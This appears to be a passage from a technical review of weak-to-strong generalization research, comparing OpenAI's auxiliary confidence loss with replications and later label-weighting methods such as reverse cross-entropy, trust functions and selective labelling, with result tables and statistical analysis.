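Even with naive finetuning, larger students consistently repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues found this surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit the weak labels, errors included. They did not use early stopping in this comparison, so the larger students had time to learn the errors. The trend also appeared in cross-entropy, which takes account of the student's probabilities as well as its final answers.

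Their explanation is that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when finetuning data is limited. They point to similar findings in knowledge distillation, where a student model trains to reproduce a teacher model's predictions. Furlanello and colleagues (2018) and Stanton and colleagues (2021) found that students reproduce their teachers' predictions surprisingly poorly, even when they have enough capacity to match them.

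A small student may also make many of its supervisor's mistakes without copying them, simply because the two have much the same abilities and probably find the same questions hard. To test this, one could train the same student on true labels and count how many of the supervisor's mistakes it still makes. The difference between that count and the count for the student trained on the supervisor's labels would be a better measure of copying, but the paper does not report it.

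A student can disagree with its supervisor in chess without correcting the mistake, because a position has many possible moves and a student that rejects a bad one can still choose another bad one. In chess too, larger students agreed less with their supervisors, even though their PGR was lower.

### When a student can correct its teacher

According to a theory paper summarised in a 2025 LessWrong post on weak-to-strong generalization, a student improves on its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. This is only an outline of the theory, because the post's author admits to not having absorbed the technical arguments.

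Suppose 100 questions look alike to the student, the correct answer to all of them is "yes", and the supervisor gets 80 right. If the student has to give every question the same probability of "yes", it minimises its loss by setting that probability to 0.8, so it answers all 100 correctly. To reproduce the 20 mistakes, it would have to answer "no" to everything, which would contradict the other 80 labels.

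Now suppose the 20 mistakes are all on long questions. A student that can tell long questions from short ones can fit both groups of labels, and given enough training it will copy every mistake.

On this account, greater capacity should make copying easier, because a larger model can draw finer distinctions. OpenAI found the opposite trend, probably because capacity determines what a student can learn eventually, while a short finetuning run mostly brings out what it can learn quickly. Pretraining has made the real task easy for a large model to pick up, but has done little to prepare it to learn the quirks of a particular small model.

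The LessWrong post also argues that a larger model cannot always imitate a smaller one, even if it can represent everything the smaller one can. Suppose a teacher believes that a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, and thinks the two equally likely. Labels sampled from it one at a time will look like tosses of a fair coin. A student that knows only the same two possibilities cannot reproduce this pattern, because it would need a third possibility, that the coin is fair. A reader objected that the example is unfair, since the teacher never expected a mixture of heads and tails.

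The author expects correction to break down eventually, as the gap between teacher and student grows and the weak labels accumulate. Text from weak models in the student's pretraining data could make this happen sooner, because the student would already have learned to predict how those models answer. This is a greater concern for newer models, whose training data may contain far more AI-generated text.

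The post's proposed remedy is to limit the total influence of the weak labels, so that each one counts for less as their number grows. Giving every label the same reduced weight would only slow the student's imitation of them. The confidence loss reduces the labels' weight and also trains the student towards its own answers, but it doesn't limit their total influence. Each new example can still change the parameters that all the student's answers depend on.

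The example of the 100 questions also suggests why timing matters for the confidence loss. If the student learns to answer "yes" to everything before it learns the supervisor's mistakes, the rising weight $\alpha$ will reinforce "yes" on the long questions, but if it learns the mistakes during the warm-up, the loss will reinforce those instead. The loss should therefore work best against errors that take a long time to learn. Consistent with this, it helped much less in the test where every prompt stated the supervisor's answer.

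## Repeating the confidence-loss result on open-weight models

Researchers outside OpenAI can't repeat its experiments exactly, because the company has not released the models it used. They have instead tried the auxiliary confidence loss on open-weight models, with a much smaller gap between supervisor and student. The loss has made little difference on language tasks and has sometimes lowered accuracy, but it has done better on images.

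### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI used Alibaba's Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Meta's Llama 3 8B. The tests covered OpenAI's 22 language datasets, a second version of one of them, and two other datasets, for a total of 25. On four of these, the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999, which left no gap to recover, so EleutherAI compared methods on the other 21. One of the excluded datasets was OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. A near-perfect score on it is surprising for such a small supervisor and may mean that the prepared data gave away the answers, which would be another reason to exclude the dataset.

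EleutherAI's scores are ROC AUC, not accuracy. ROC AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen "yes" example above a randomly chosen "no" example, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the student's probabilities, so a student that becomes more confident or stops saying "yes" too often gets the same score if that order doesn't change. The balancing step in the confidence loss encourages students to correct an excess of "yes" answers, which would raise the accuracy that OpenAI reported, but EleutherAI's scores may not reflect that part of the benefit.

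EleutherAI finetuned both models with LoRA at rank 8 for three passes over the data. It stopped training the student early based on the student's ROC AUC on held-out weak labels. The confidence loss had a weight of $\alpha = 0.5$ and a threshold at the median of the student's last 32 predictions.

The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 datasets. EleutherAI used the confidence loss by default, so this result did not test naive finetuning. To measure what the loss contributed, EleutherAI also trained students with ordinary cross-entropy. Students trained with the confidence loss did better on 16 of the 21.

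Whether 16 wins out of 21 is convincing depends on the statistical test. EleutherAI ran two one-sided tests, which check only for an improvement. The last row of the table is an additional calculation from the same 16 wins.

| Test | What it takes into account | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | the actual size of each gain or loss | 0.135 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | the direction of each difference and its rank by size | 0.079 |
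| Sign test | only the number of gains and losses | 0.013 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the loss made no difference. For the sign test, it is the chance of at least 16 heads in 21 tosses of a fair coin, which is 27,896 out of 2,097,152, or about 0.013. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05, and only the sign test gives one.

The evidence weakens as the tests take more account of size, which suggests that the losses were fewer but larger than the gains. The Wilcoxon test ranks the 21 differences by size, from smallest (1) to largest (21), and its p-value of 0.079 implies that the five losses had an average rank of about 15, against just under 10 for the 16 gains. If the losses had been of typical size, with an average rank of 11, the p-value would have been about 0.02.

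On new tasks of this kind, the loss should therefore give a small gain more often than not, with some risk of a larger drop in performance, but even that is uncertain. The sign test looks impressive partly because it was run after the 16 wins were known, and EleutherAI tried three modified losses, which made it more likely that at least one would do well by chance. The datasets also overlap, since two are versions of the same science questions. The t-test implies that the average gain was only about a quarter of the standard deviation between datasets. If that ratio is right, it would take about 46 datasets to bring the t-test's p-value down to 0.05.

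### Other losses and relabelling

EleutherAI's results with its two other losses were no more convincing. The entropy loss is the unrounded version of the confidence loss. The confidence-window loss is ordinary cross-entropy, except that it skips any example on which the student is currently confident, meaning that the student's probability is further from 0.5 than a set distance. EleutherAI set that distance to the weak labels' median distance from 0.5.

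If that median is 0.3, a typical weak label is 0.2 or 0.8. A student that gives "yes" a probability of 0.85 is 0.35 away from 0.5, so training skips the example and the weak label can't change the student's answer. At 0.7, the student is only 0.2 away, so it trains on the weak label at full strength. The confidence loss also protects confident answers, but it most strongly reinforces answers near the threshold. The window doesn't reinforce those answers, which may be why it did not help.

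EleutherAI also used the trained student to relabel the training set, then trained a fresh copy of the same model, Llama 3 8B, on the new labels. It did this twice. If the first student is more accurate than its supervisor on the training set, the second learns from better labels and would do no worse than the first even if it imitated them perfectly. The students trained on the new labels did not consistently improve on the first.

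EleutherAI saw a danger in repeating this many times, because each round gives the student's existing tendencies more influence and the supervisor less. The student might eventually learn whichever distinction is easiest for it, even if that isn't the intended task.

EleutherAI also fitted two simple classifiers to the middle-layer activations of Llama 3 8B. One took a vote among the 50 most similar training examples, and the other was a logistic regression. These restrict the student to patterns already prominent in its activations, which should make the supervisor's errors harder to learn. EleutherAI used the classifiers directly as students and also to produce new labels for finetuning. Both approaches did poorly on many datasets, though they occasionally beat the ordinary student.

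None of the methods EleutherAI tried gave a consistent improvement, so it suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already elicit nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. If so, much of the remaining gap to the ceiling isn't knowledge the strong model already had. The ceiling model can learn new things from the true labels it trains on, so its score may overstate what it knew beforehand. The results don't establish this, because they would look the same if the strong model knew more and the methods failed to elicit it. EleutherAI also warns that its negative results may not apply to larger models.

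### The size of the gap

Based on the results of Burns and colleagues, the confidence loss should have a small effect on these models. EleutherAI marked the part of OpenAI's plot where its two models should fall, and the loss has little effect in that region.

To find that part of the plot, EleutherAI had to estimate compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. EleutherAI assumed that developers increase the two in proportion, so compute grows with the square of the parameter count. Llama 3 8B has 16 times as many parameters as Qwen1.5 0.5B, which gives it $16^2 = 256$ times the compute. In OpenAI's experiments, the widest gap in compute was a factor of about ten million.

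The assumption about tokens is a rule of thumb, and companies often train small models on much more text than it implies. Without that assumption, the gap is 16 times the ratio of the student's training text to the teacher's.

| Student's training text relative to supervisor's | Compute gap | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| the same amount | 16 times | 1.2 |
| 5 times as much | 80 times | 1.9 |
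| 16 times as much (EleutherAI's assumption) | 256 times | 2.4 |
| 100 times as much | 1,600 times | 3.2 |

To match the seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute that OpenAI's models spanned, Llama 3 8B would need to have been trained on about 600,000 times as much text as its supervisor, which is implausible.

Llama 3 8B's position on the plot is less certain than the gap between it and its supervisor. EleutherAI assumed that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters, which OpenAI has not confirmed. Under the square rule, Llama 3 8B would have about 1/60,000 of GPT-4's compute. If Meta trained it on more text than the rule implies, it belongs much further up OpenAI's scale, among the larger students. This would not change the prediction much, because the loss helped little in OpenAI's experiments when supervisor and student were close in size.

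EleutherAI's result is therefore compatible with OpenAI's, but it does not confirm the large gains, because EleutherAI tested the loss only in settings where OpenAI had found little effect.

### Matched and shifted data

In OpenAI's experiments, the supervisor trained on the same kind of data that it later labelled. Human supervisors may not have that advantage. For example, a radiologist who knows one type of scanner may misread images from another. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues tested what happens when the supervisor has to label unfamiliar data in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025). They focused on a new method that combines several supervisors, but they also used a single supervisor to compare naive finetuning, the confidence loss and bootstrapping.

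Most of Jeon and colleagues' language tests used Amazon reviews, where the task is to judge sentiment. The matched data came from the same group of reviewers as the supervisor's training data, while the shifted data came from other reviewers. In the medical tests, the supervisor trained on questions from an Indian exam and labelled questions from an American one. The students were Meditron models, which specialise in medicine. For bootstrapping, the researchers put one model of 3 billion parameters between supervisor and student.

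The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, with the PGR in brackets.

| Supervisor and student | Data | Supervisor | Naive | Confidence loss | Bootstrapping | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B | reviews, matched | 69.74 | 70.23 (31%) | 70.02 (17%) | 70.06 (20%) | 71.33 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5 7B | reviews, matched | 67.71 | 68.61 (53%) | 68.18 (27%) | 68.32 (36%) | 69.42 |
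| Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B | reviews, shifted | 68.17 | 68.60 (11%) | 68.19 (1%) | 68.59 (11%) | 72.15 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5 7B | reviews, shifted | 66.34 | 67.69 (30%) | 67.12 (18%) | 67.79 (33%) | 70.78 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5 14B | reviews, shifted | 66.34 | 70.97 (50%) | 70.82 (48%) | 70.00 (39%) | 75.66 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Meditron 7B | medical, shifted | 25.70 | 26.00 (18%) | 26.30 (31%) | 25.80 (5%) | 27.60 |
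| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Meditron 70B | medical, shifted | 25.70 | 27.57 (18%) | 27.54 (17%) | 27.32 (15%) | 36.37 |

Naive finetuning did better than the confidence loss in six of the seven comparisons. The differences in accuracy are small, at most 0.57 points, but in the four review tests with 7- and 8-billion-parameter students they are larger than the standard deviation between runs. The results for the 14-billion and 70-billion students are close to ties. The confidence loss did better only with Meditron 7B, where the ceiling is 27.6%, not much better than guessing among four answers. Its 0.3-point lead there means little, even though it looks substantial as a PGR.

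Bootstrapping did no better overall. It was slightly ahead of naive finetuning in one of the seven tests, level in another and behind in the other five.

The students had more training examples in the shifted tests, so differences between the matched and shifted rows may not be due to the shift alone. Comparisons between methods within a row avoid this problem.

The image experiments gave a different result. The supervisor was AlexNet, the early image classifier that OpenAI had also used. The student was a linear classifier on top of DINO ViT-B/8, a larger vision model whose parameters stayed fixed. Bootstrapping used a DINO ResNet-50 as the intermediate model. The matched test used ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The three shifted tests used wildlife photographs from new camera locations (iWildCam), tissue images from new hospitals (Camelyon17) and satellite images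 from different periods (FMoW). The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Dataset | Data | Supervisor | Naive | Confidence loss | Bootstrapping | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | matched | 54.90 | 66.83 (61%) | 68.26 (68%) | 65.72 (55%) | 74.49 |
| iWildCam | shifted | 43.83 | 46.82 (4%) | 47.97 (7%) | 48.76 (8%) | 94.76 |
| Camelyon17 | shifted | 66.90 | 67.83 (2%) | 68.90 (6%) | 70.84 (12%) | 97.93 |
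| FMoW | shifted | 26.18 | 25.68 (−1%) | 24.75 (−4%) | 25.97 (−0.4%) | 59.72 |

On ImageNet, the confidence loss scored 1.4 points higher than naive finetuning, a gain more than ten times the standard deviation between runs. This is the clearest success for the loss outside OpenAI's language experiments. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so OpenAI's rule of marking half of each batch "yes" can't apply there in its original form.

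With the same two architectures, OpenAI's naive student reached a PGR of 42%, while Jeon and colleagues' reached 61%. Jeon and colleagues retrained AlexNet's output layer and searched for good training settings, which may explain the difference. This 19-point difference is larger than the 7 points that the confidence loss added, so a weakly tuned baseline could easily produce an apparent 7-point gain.

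On the shifted images, bootstrapping had the best average of the three methods on every dataset. Its 3-point lead over naive finetuning on Camelyon17 is the most convincing, since the differences on the other two datasets are within or close to the spread between runs. None of the methods came near the ceiling. Naive finetuning can even leave the student worse than its supervisor under a shift. When Jeon and colleagues distorted ImageNet photographs in 19 ways, such as blurring them or adding noise, this happened with 11 of the distortions.

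The split between language and images also appeared with other pairs of models. When GPT-2 supervised four newer language models, the confidence loss gave a lower PGR, averaged over the classification tasks, than naive finetuning every time, by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points. When two other small vision models supervised two larger ones, its average PGR was higher every time, by 0.2 to 8 points.

The results may differ because some students outperformed their supervisors by more than others, and the confidence loss should help only a student whose own answers are better than its supervisor's. On ImageNet, the naive student was 12 points more accurate than AlexNet, and the loss helped. On FMoW, the naive student was slightly worse than its supervisor, and the loss lowered its accuracy further. In the matched review tests, the student's advantage was less than a point. This explanation does not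 fit the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student, which was more than 4 points better than its supervisor but still did not benefit from the loss.

How Jeon and colleagues applied the loss may also have affected their results. They used OpenAI's original implementation, which may have included the abrupt warm-up in the released code. That code also sets the threshold from the average weak label, and this average is less reliable when the supervisor labels unfamiliar data.

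Jeon and colleagues also trained models to write replies that people would prefer, but they could not use the confidence loss there. The loss mixes the supervisor's and student's probabilities for a shared set of answers. In this test the supervisor scored pairs of replies and the student generated text, so they had no such set.

### A smaller weight on preference data

OpenAI's confidence loss failed on ChatGPT preference data, but Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, report a slight gain on a public preference dataset with a much smaller weight of $\alpha = 0.2$. They used the four sizes of GPT-2 as supervisors and students. Each model judged which of two replies was more harmless. The students trained on 4,000 weakly labelled pairs for one pass, in batches of 16. Yao and colleagues repeated each run with three random seeds.

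They chose the small weight because the confidence loss can be unstable in small batches. With the threshold at the batch median, even a perfect student would get about 10% of its hardened predictions wrong in batches of 16, compared with 7% in batches of 32.

With $\alpha = 0.2$, the weak label still makes up 80% of the training target. In the earlier example, the student gave "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the weak label gave it 0.3. The target is $0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.44$, so the student's answer would eventually change to "no". At OpenAI's weights of 0.5 and 0.75, it would stay "yes". Yao and colleagues' result is therefore evidence for a mild form of the loss, in which a confident weak label can still reverse the student's answer. It does not show that OpenAI's settings would work on preference data.

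The evidence for the gain is also weak, because Yao and colleagues infer it by comparing two separate bar charts, without a significance test. The size gap between the weak and strong models was narrow too, since the largest GPT-2 has only about a dozen times as many parameters as the smallest.

Their main proposal was to reverse the cross-entropy, so that the student's probability $p$ and the weak label $y_w$ change places:

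$$-\,p\log y_w \;-\; (1-p)\log(1-y_w).$$

The gradient on the student's logit is then

$$p(1-p)\,\log\frac{1-y_w}{y_w}.$$

This gradient is close to zero when the student is confident, because $p(1-p)$ is small, and when the supervisor is unsure, because the logarithm is near zero when $y_w$ is near 0.5. The student therefore learns mostly from confident labels on questions where it is undecided. In the same example, with $p = 0.8$ and $y_w = 0.3$, the gradient is 0.14, compared with 0.5 for naive finetuning and 0.15 for the confidence loss at $\alpha = 0.5$.

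The reversed loss reduces the supervisor's influence on the student about as much as the confidence loss does here, and it doesn't need a threshold or depend on batch size. However, it never pushes the student away from the supervisor's answer. With enough training on that single example, the student would come to agree confidently with the supervisor.

On the GPT-2 models, reverse cross-entropy matched or exceeded the ordinary version in 10 of 12 comparisons. Replacing the ordinary cross-entropy term in the confidence loss with the reversed one also consistently improved results. The advantage was less clear with Pythia, another family of small open-weight models, where the reversed losses did better in only 7 of 12 comparisons. Yao and colleagues suggest that Pythia supervisors make fewer errors, so the reversed loss has fewer to filter out.

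They also prove a guarantee for a closely related loss, the reverse KL divergence, which is the reverse cross-entropy minus the student's entropy. Under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the amount the two disagree. The proof assumes that training changes only the last layer and that the model's existing representation is good enough to solve the task perfectly. Neither condition held in the experiments, where some students did worse than their supervisors.

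*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) combines the ordinary and reversed losses, with a balance that depends on how far each weak label is from 0.5.

### Tests with wider gaps

None of these open-weight tests has a compute gap close to seven orders of magnitude. The largest parameter ratio is 140, with Qwen2.5 0.5B supervising Meditron 70B. Even under EleutherAI's square rule, this is a compute gap of about 20,000 times, or just over four orders of magnitude. The confidence loss and naive finetuning performed almost equally on that pair. The pairs with GPT-2 as supervisor may have wider compute gaps than their parameter ratios would imply, because GPT-2 dates from 2019 and was trained on far less text than recent models. The confidence loss gave no benefit in those tests either.

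These results are some evidence against a large effect at moderate gaps, but most of them come from shifted data, which OpenAI did not test. The shifted review tests show a slight hint of the trend OpenAI reported. With the same Qwen supervisor, PGR was 13 percentage points lower with the confidence loss than with naive finetuning for the 7-billion-parameter student, but only 2 points lower for the 14-billion-parameter one. Two students are too few to establish a trend.

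A closer test of OpenAI's claim would use its yes-or-no language datasets, with matched data and a much larger student. Under the square rule, a gap of seven orders of magnitude requires a student with about 3,200 times as many parameters as its supervisor, or roughly 400 billion if the supervisor is the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million. Open-weight models of that size exist, but finetuning one is expensive. Testing several students from one model family with the same supervisor would show whether the advantage of the confidence loss grows with the gap, as it did in OpenAI's experiments.

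## Methods that decide which weak labels to trust

At any given training step, the auxiliary confidence loss gives every weak label the same weight, regardless of the supervisor's confidence. The "confidence" in its name refers to the student's confidence. Many later methods instead estimate how likely each of the supervisor's labels is to be right, then discard the doubtful ones or reduce their influence.

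A soft label reflects the supervisor's uncertainty, and naive finetuning trains the student to reproduce that uncertainty. Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the weak label gives it 0.55. Both probabilities favor "yes", but the gradient on the student's logit is 0.35, which pushes the student's probability strongly down towards 0.55. A method that treated the label as weak evidence for "yes" would hardly change the student's probability.

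The simplest method is to filter the labels. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5–20% of weak labels in which the supervisor was most confident, and this helped only when the labels were very poor. Filtering trades quantity for accuracy, and accuracy can't improve much when the labels are already good. It also keeps the supervisor's confident mistakes.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) measures reliability by rewording each prompt several times and checking whether the supervisor's answers agree. The method then removes labels with inconsistent answers from the training set or gives them less weight. It needs no true labels and improved results on four datasets. However, it can't detect errors that the supervisor repeats under every wording, such as those caused by always preferring the longer answer.

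### An adaptive weight for images

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, kept the form of the confidence loss but replaced the fixed weight $\alpha$ with a weight $\beta$ that the program recalculates for each image:

$$\beta = \frac{e^{\text{CE}(p,h)}}{e^{\text{CE}(p,h)} + e^{\text{CE}(p,h_w)}}.$$

$p$ is the student's probability distribution over the classes, $h$ is the student's top class, and $h_w$ is the supervisor's top class. The method is meant to make the student rely on its own prediction when it is confident and on the weak label otherwise.

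The printed formula does the opposite. The exponential of a cross-entropy against a single class is 1 divided by the student's probability for that class, so

$$\beta = \frac{p(h_w)}{p(h) + p(h_w)}.$$

When student and supervisor agree, $\beta$ is 0.5. If the student assigns probability 0.95 to its own answer and 0.05 to the supervisor's, $\beta$ is 0.05 and the weak label gets 95% of the weight. The weak label therefore gets the most weight when the student assigns it the least probability. Putting a minus sign in front of each cross-entropy would change $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.95 in this example. Anyone who reimplements the loss should check which version the released code uses.

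Guo and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The table shows the percent accuracy of students trained only on weak labels, averaged over three runs. Plain distillation, which trains the student to match the supervisor's probabilities, is about as accurate as naive finetuning.

| Supervisor and student | Supervisor | Plain distillation | Confidence loss | Adaptive loss | True labels |
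|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet-V1, ResNet32×4 | 72.40 | 77.92 | 78.25 | 78.48 | 79.90 |
| ShuffleNet-V1, WRN-40-2 | 72.40 | 76.45 | 76.37 | 76.66 | 77.20 |
| MobileNet-V2, VGG13 | 66.85 | 72.13 | 72.51 | 72.93 | 75.26 |
| MobileNet-V2, ResNet50 | 66.85 | 73.32 | 74.48 | 74.67 | 80.43 |
| ShuffleNet-V2, ResNet32×4 | 74.44 | 78.27 | 78.81 | 79.04 | 79.90 |

The adaptive loss scored highest on all five pairs, but it beat the confidence loss by only 0.2 to 0.4 points. Guo and colleagues put their training settings in a supplement, and a better choice of $\alpha$ could plausibly close the gap. The confidence loss beat plain distillation on four pairs, by up to 1.2 points, which fits its better record on images than on language.

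*Vision Superalignment* also claims that some students outperform models trained on true labels. In the CIFAR-100 tests, the students that did so had learned from both the true and the weak labels.

### Reversing the loss for uncertain labels

Confidence-adaptive cross-entropy, from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, uses ordinary cross-entropy when the supervisor's confidence in a label is above a threshold, and the reverse cross-entropy that Yao and colleagues used when it is below. The user sets the threshold by choosing what percentage of the labels to treat as uncertain.

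The reversed loss suits uncertain labels because it is linear in $p$, so its minimum is always at 0 or 1, whichever the label favours. With a label of 0.55, ordinary cross-entropy is lowest at $p = 0.55$ and the reversed loss at $p = 1$. In the earlier example, where the student predicts 0.9, the reversed loss raises that prediction slightly (a gradient of −0.02), whereas ordinary cross-entropy lowers it (a gradient of 0.35).

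To test this, the researchers shrank every weak label towards 0.5. At the most extreme setting, a label of 0.9 became 0.5004. Accuracy fell quickly with ordinary cross-entropy but stayed high with the reversed loss. Shrinking the labels lowers their confidence without making more of them wrong, so the experiment shows that the reversed loss tolerates low-confidence labels but doesn't show that it tolerates incorrect ones.

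The main comparison used two preference datasets and six pairs of models from the GPT-2 and Qwen families, with students of up to 14 billion parameters. The table averages the published accuracies over the six pairs.

| Loss | CAI-Harmless | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy (naive) | 95.23 | 67.36 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | 94.93 | 68.03 |
| Confidence loss | 95.15 | 67.96 |
| Confidence-adaptive | 95.54 | 68.38 |
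| Symmetric cross-entropy | 95.31 | 68.65 |

The confidence-adaptive loss beat the confidence loss in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by 0.4 points on average. But symmetric cross-entropy, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2019, did about as well as the confidence-adaptive loss. It adds the ordinary and reversed losses in the same proportions for every label, regardless of the supervisor's confidence. The gain may therefore come more from using the reversed loss at all than from choosing where to use it.

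According to the paper, the warm-up for the confidence loss needs careful tuning, but the main text doesn't describe any, and the table doesn't show how much results varied between runs. The confidence loss beat naive finetuning for all six pairs on HH-RLHF, by up to 1.7 points, but for only one pair on CAI-Harmless. These results, and the slight gain that Yao and colleagues saw with a smaller weight, suggest that the loss can sometimes help on preference data, where OpenAI found that it failed.

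### Weighting preference pairs

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, carry the supervisor's confidence over to students that write replies. The supervisor scores two replies to a prompt, and the higher score marks the preferred one. The student then trains with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred replies more probable relative to rejected ones. The new step multiplies the loss on each pair by

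$$C = 2\,\sigma(s^+ - s^-) - 1,$$

where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the supervisor's scores for the preferred and rejected replies. If the supervisor gives its choice a probability of 0.55, the pair has a weight of 0.1. At 0.95, the weight is 0.9.

The supervisors were OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained on 30% of the human labels, and the students had up to 14 billion parameters. Afzali and colleagues score a student by how often a separate reward model rates its reply higher than the one the same model gave before preference training. For the two largest students, across three datasets and three variants of DPO, the average score was 69.1% with weighting and 65.7% with an earlier method that uses weak labels without weights. Weighting scored higher in 16 of the 18 comparisons.

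That comparison changes how the supervisors are trained as well as how the labels are weighted. The earlier method's supervisors matched human labels only 55% of the time on average, against 65% for the new ones. A separate experiment isolates the weighting better by using the same Qwen supervisor for both versions. Weights from 0.5 to 1 averaged 69.4% and weights from 0 to 1 averaged 72.7%, though both figures come from single runs. Near-ties apparently do harm unless their weight is close to zero.

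Weighting also beat keeping only the most confident 30% or 40% of pairs in all six tests, scoring 0.6 to 10.6 points higher than the better of the two filters. On average, though, training on the most confident 30% still beat training on all the weak labels. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding, since a supervisor that chooses correctly between two options about 65% of the time is a poor one.

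The most striking claim is that weighted weak labels beat human labels. With OPT-1.3B as the student, they scored 68.8% on average, against 66.4% for the complete human-labelled set. However, each student first learned to imitate the replies its own annotator preferred, so the students had different starting points, and a higher score can mean a worse starting point. The judge was also a reward model, not a person. The main experiments don't include the confidence loss, which has no ready form for a student that writes text.

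### Learning to recognise reliable labels

The probability a supervisor states for its label is only one sign of whether the label is right. *Trust Functions* looks for a better sign in the supervisor's activations.

1. Collect labelled questions of the same format as the task, such as multiple choice, from another dataset.
2. Run the supervisor on them, save its last-layer activations at the final token of each answer, and mark each answer right or wrong.
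3. Train a small neural network, the trust function, to predict from the activations whether the answer is right.
4. Run the supervisor on the unlabelled task data, score its answers with the trust function, and finetune the student on the highest-scoring ones.

In the knowledge tests, the trust function was trained on MMLU exam questions and then filtered labels for five other sets of multiple-choice questions. About 98% of the labels it kept were correct. In the chess tests, it was trained on one set of lichess puzzles and filtered labels for another. The table gives the accuracy of the largest students in percent.

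| Task and student | Supervisor | Untrained student | Naive | Most confident labels | Trust function | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Chess, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

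*Trust Functions* reports "recovery", which measures improvement from the untrained student's score, whereas PGR measures it from the supervisor's. Recovery is stricter on the knowledge questions, where both untrained students beat their supervisors. There, Qwen3-14B would have a PGR of 0.78 before any training and 0.97 after naive finetuning, which leaves almost no room for improvement. The OLMo2 student is better evidence, because the trust function raised its recovery from 12% to 96%. Recovery can be more lenient than PGR on chess, where the untrained students score 0. Naive finetuning gave OLMo2-13B a recovery of 70% on chess but a PGR of only 0.38.

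On chess, Qwen3-14B did better with filtered weak labels than with true ones. This is mostly because of which puzzles the filter selected, since the true-label student trained on a different set of the same size. When the researchers kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the correct ones, the student scored 43.6%. The filter tends to select easy puzzles, but that alone doesn't explain the result, because a student trained on a random selection with the same mix of difficulty scored only 35.9%.

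A small labelled sample from the task itself can tell the user how strict to be. For a trust threshold $\theta$, let $n$ be the number of sample labels that pass and $\hat r$ the share of those that are wrong. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error rate above the threshold is no more than

$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If 500 labels pass and $\delta$ is 0.05, the square-root term in the bound is about 0.055, so the bound stays under 10% only if at most 4.5% of those labels are wrong. In one test, the loosest threshold that met a 10% limit kept 16% of the data. The guarantee holds for a threshold fixed in advance and weakens when the user tries many thresholds.

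The main experiments do not include the confidence loss, and a comparison would be uneven anyway because the trust function learns from extra true labels. The trust function also works less well when the format changes, for example from multiple choice to chess. It uses activations that only a model can supply, so it would need a different input if the supervisor were human.

### Trusting the student's knowledge

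In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) use weak labels only for questions the student probably cannot answer. They train the student to estimate P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer to a question. The training questions come from ARC, a school science dataset with known answers. The target is "I know" if the student answers a question correctly and "I don't know" otherwise.

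On the task data, the student's own answer replaces the weak label for any question with a P(IK) above 0.8. For the remaining questions, the new label is 90% the original weak label and 10% an average of the labels on similar questions in the batch. The student then trains on the mixture.

This is one of the few studies to test the confidence loss on yes-or-no language tasks like OpenAI's with a fairly large size gap between student and supervisor. The student, Qwen-14B, had about 110 times as many parameters as the supervisor, GPT-2. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the PGR in brackets.

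| Supervisor and dataset | Naive | Confidence loss | Guo's adaptive loss | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 77.90 (46%) | 82.20 (61%) | 74.00 (32%) | 83.30 (65%) |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 65.89 (4%) | 62.22 (−11%) | 62.83 (−8%) | 68.64 (15%) |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 71.99 (21%) | 73.37 (27%) | 67.77 (3%) | 75.11 (35%) |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 88.10 (45%) | 89.50 (59%) | 89.60 (60%) | 90.60 (71%) |
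| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 80.85 (18%) | 82.53 (33%) | 81.79 (26%) | 83.39 (41%) |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 81.37 (21%) | 81.34 (21%) | 80.13 (9%) | 83.85 (45%) |

The confidence loss beat naive finetuning in four of the six tests and tied in one. On BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, it left the student less accurate than its supervisor. Guo's adaptive loss did worse than naive finetuning in four tests, so its small advantage on images did not carry over to language.

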